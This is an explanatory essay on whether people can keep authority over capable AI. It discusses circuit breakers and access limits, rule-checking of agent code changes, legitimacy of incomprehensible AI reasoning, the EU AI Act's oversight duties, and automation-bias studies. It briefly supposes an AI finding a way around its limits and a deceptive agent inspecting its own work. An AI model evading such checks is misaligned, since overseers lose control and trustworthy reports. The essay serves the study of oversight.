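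They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, minimal access rights, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. The line of code that blocks any payment above $20,000 is a limit of this type. They don't propose that a person approve every decision, because she would either approve them without scrutiny or lose out to a less careful competitor. They predict that human work will increasingly consist of instructing and supervising AI systems. They also expect markets to help, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Waymo, for example, was the most cautious of four companies developing self-driving cars and has done well, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its license and closed. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that controlling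 AI without aligning its goals does not seem particularly hard.

Critics have questioned several parts of this view. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant trained teams with good tools, and that biology does not fix what such teams can do.

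Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people often give to charity willingly, so the donations don't show persuasion against self-interest. Even so, the result makes it harder to assume that human persuaders are close to the limit of how persuasive anything can be.

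*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer* asks what people will do if AI takes over most of an executive's decisions. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brain power, but it is unclear where they would go when machines replace that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they will supervise, which also takes brain power. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that AI may affect society gradually at first and still differ fundamentally from earlier technologies.

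*But AI is Different* argues that this last kind of objection is too easy, because anyone can dismiss a historical comparison by imagining an AI so capable that the comparison fails. This makes the claim that AI differs in kind impossible to test. A commenter that identified itself as an AI agent replied that the same doubt applies to people who are confident that AI resembles past cases. It argued that caution is the sensible response if nobody knows which comparison is right.

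The comparison between an AI and a person with AI tools leaves out whether the tools obey her. A general with an army is more powerful than any soldier in it, but only while the soldiers follow orders. An AI system's ability adds to a person's own if she can judge its advice. If she can only defer to it, as in chess, the team may be very powerful while she has little control over what it does. Her power then depends on the access limits and circuit breakers, and on the AI not finding a way around them.

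### Checking the rules instead of the work

In software, people may be able to keep authority by checking something smaller than the work itself. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) addresses the problem that reviewers, like Aguirre's slow executive, cannot keep up with AI agents. It proposes that people approve a project's decisions and contracts, and that machines check every change against them. Decisions record what the owners chose and why, and contracts fix what the parts of a program may expect from one another. Reviewers can still read these because there are few of them, they are short, and they rarely change.

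The payroll manager, for example, could read 60 rules, such as "night shifts pay 25% more", instead of 20,000 lines of code. A program would then test the code against each rule.

The method depends on keeping the rules up to date. If the night bonus rises to 30% and nobody updates the record, an agent can follow the record perfectly and underpay the nurses. Gholinejad models this risk with the formula

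E = r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × (1 − ρd).

- E is the number of changes per week that rest on an outdated record and get past review.
- r is the number of changes per week.
- s is the chance that any one record is outdated, and k is the number of records that a change relies on.
- ρ is the share of changes that somebody or something reviews, and d is the chance that a review catches the problem.

Gholinejad's illustrative values are 5 records per change, a 5% chance that each is outdated, and reviewers who catch 80% of the problems in what they read. A program catches 90%. If people can read 100 changes a week, the formula gives these results:

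| Review | Changes per week | Outdated changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 100 | 4.5 |
| People read as much as they can | 1,000 | 208 |
| A program checks every change | 1,000 | 23 |
| A program checks every change, and only 1% of records are outdated | 1,000 | 5 |

With people as the only reviewers, ten times as many changes lead to 46 times as many escapes. A more capable agent does not solve this, because it can't tell from the code that the hospital has changed its policy. (Some changes based on an outdated record will still be correct, so the table overstates the number of real errors.)

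Gholinejad also argues that authority need not follow capability. An agent may predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer without being entitled to make that decision, because the owners have to answer for the costs and risks. In this proposal, agents suggest changes to the rules and people decide. This division of roles stays the same as agents improve, and exercising authority should become easier.

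There is little evidence for the method. Gholinejad labels this claim about authority as opinion and reports no measured effect of OSTEON, the product that implements the proposal. OSTEON's developer never used its decision records while building it. Gholinejad did examine 452 of the most popular public software projects on GitHub. Nearly half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In a typical file that mentioned the locations of other files, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on how one counts. This suggests that written guidance often fails to match the project it describes, but the study does not show that the mismatch misleads agents.

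As the work speeds up, there may also be too many warnings about outdated records for people to deal with. In the current version, the agent itself compares each change with the project's decisions, which may be fine if the agent is honest but would leave a deceptive agent inspecting its own work.

Even accurate rules leave gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) observes that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. A contract to buy peas may not cover rotten peas. People fill such gaps with custom, common sense and, if necessary, a judge. The payroll manager's 60 rules may not cover a nurse who dies mid-month, and a program that satisfies every rule could still send her family a demand for repayment.

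### Reasons that nobody can evaluate

Rost agrees with Gholinejad that superior ability does not bring a right to decide, and cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy". But Rost doubts that people could use their authority over a system whose reasons they cannot evaluate.

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens could reasonably accept its justification. To accept or reject a justification, they have to be able to assess it. On this view, an AI that governed people for reasons no human could follow would lack legitimacy, even if the results were good.

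Rost calls reasoning *opaque* when people lack access to it or the tools to interpret it, and *incomprehensible* when they could not follow it even with full access. COMPAS, a program Wisconsin judges used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime, was opaque because its maker kept the method secret. In 2016, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score, but they had to receive warnings about its limitations and could not let it determine the sentence. Publishing the method would have removed the obstacle because it was a simple statistical one, but publication would not help people follow incomprehensible reasoning.

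Incomprehensible reasoning also undermines accountability, which requires that people can see what an authority does, question it and impose consequences. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to parliament, which can replace its leaders. If members of parliament could not understand the bank's answers, questioning it would be pointless, and they would not know when to replace its leaders. Good results from an AI would help only if people could recognize them as good without relying on the AI's word.

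Rost's strongest conclusion, that no institution could repair the loss of legitimacy, holds only if the gap is one of kind, but accountability can fail even if the gap is one of degree. Rost's example of reasoning that people can follow in principle is a judge's 200-page opinion. Suppose an AI's opinion ran to two million pages of equally clear prose. At 40 pages an hour, reading it would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work, so a defendant with a month to appeal would be no better off than if the text were incomprehensible.

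The difference affects which remedies are available. A thousand readers could get through the two million pages in 50 hours each, the court could extend the deadline, or the AI could produce a shorter argument for the same conclusion. None of these remedies would work if the reasoning involved steps that no person could ever follow. Rost accepts that if AI reasoning turns out to be merely opaque, engineers might solve the problem of legitimacy.

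Rost also considers an AI that holds authority over citizens, but overseers hold authority over the AI, so they can refuse a proposal simply because they don't understand it. The Wisconsin court relied on this power to refuse when it said that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. But if judges always follow the score, the program in effect determines the sentence.

### The legal duty to oversee

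The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires the companies that develop them to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
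- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine too much;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law does not require the overseers to match a system's intelligence or follow every step of its reasoning.

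Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed it (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, criticize the Act and similar guidelines for demanding effective oversight without treating it as an ability people have to develop. They want schools and professional training to teach it, but they have not yet tested whether this works.

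Experiments suggest that knowing a subject is not enough to keep authority over an AI that advises on it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. These radiologists could read mammograms themselves, so they deferred even without a large capability gap.

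People who oversee algorithms as part of their job may also intervene very rarely. In Poland, a program introduced in 2014 sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the group the program assigned, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas et al., 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. That figure alone does not show that the clerks were wrong to agree, since nobody knows how often the program made mistakes.

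Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He warned that a nominal overseer can make a bad algorithm look acceptable and take the blame when it fails. Green would require a government agency to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. An agency could do this by mixing known errors into the algorithm's output and counting how many its overseers catch.
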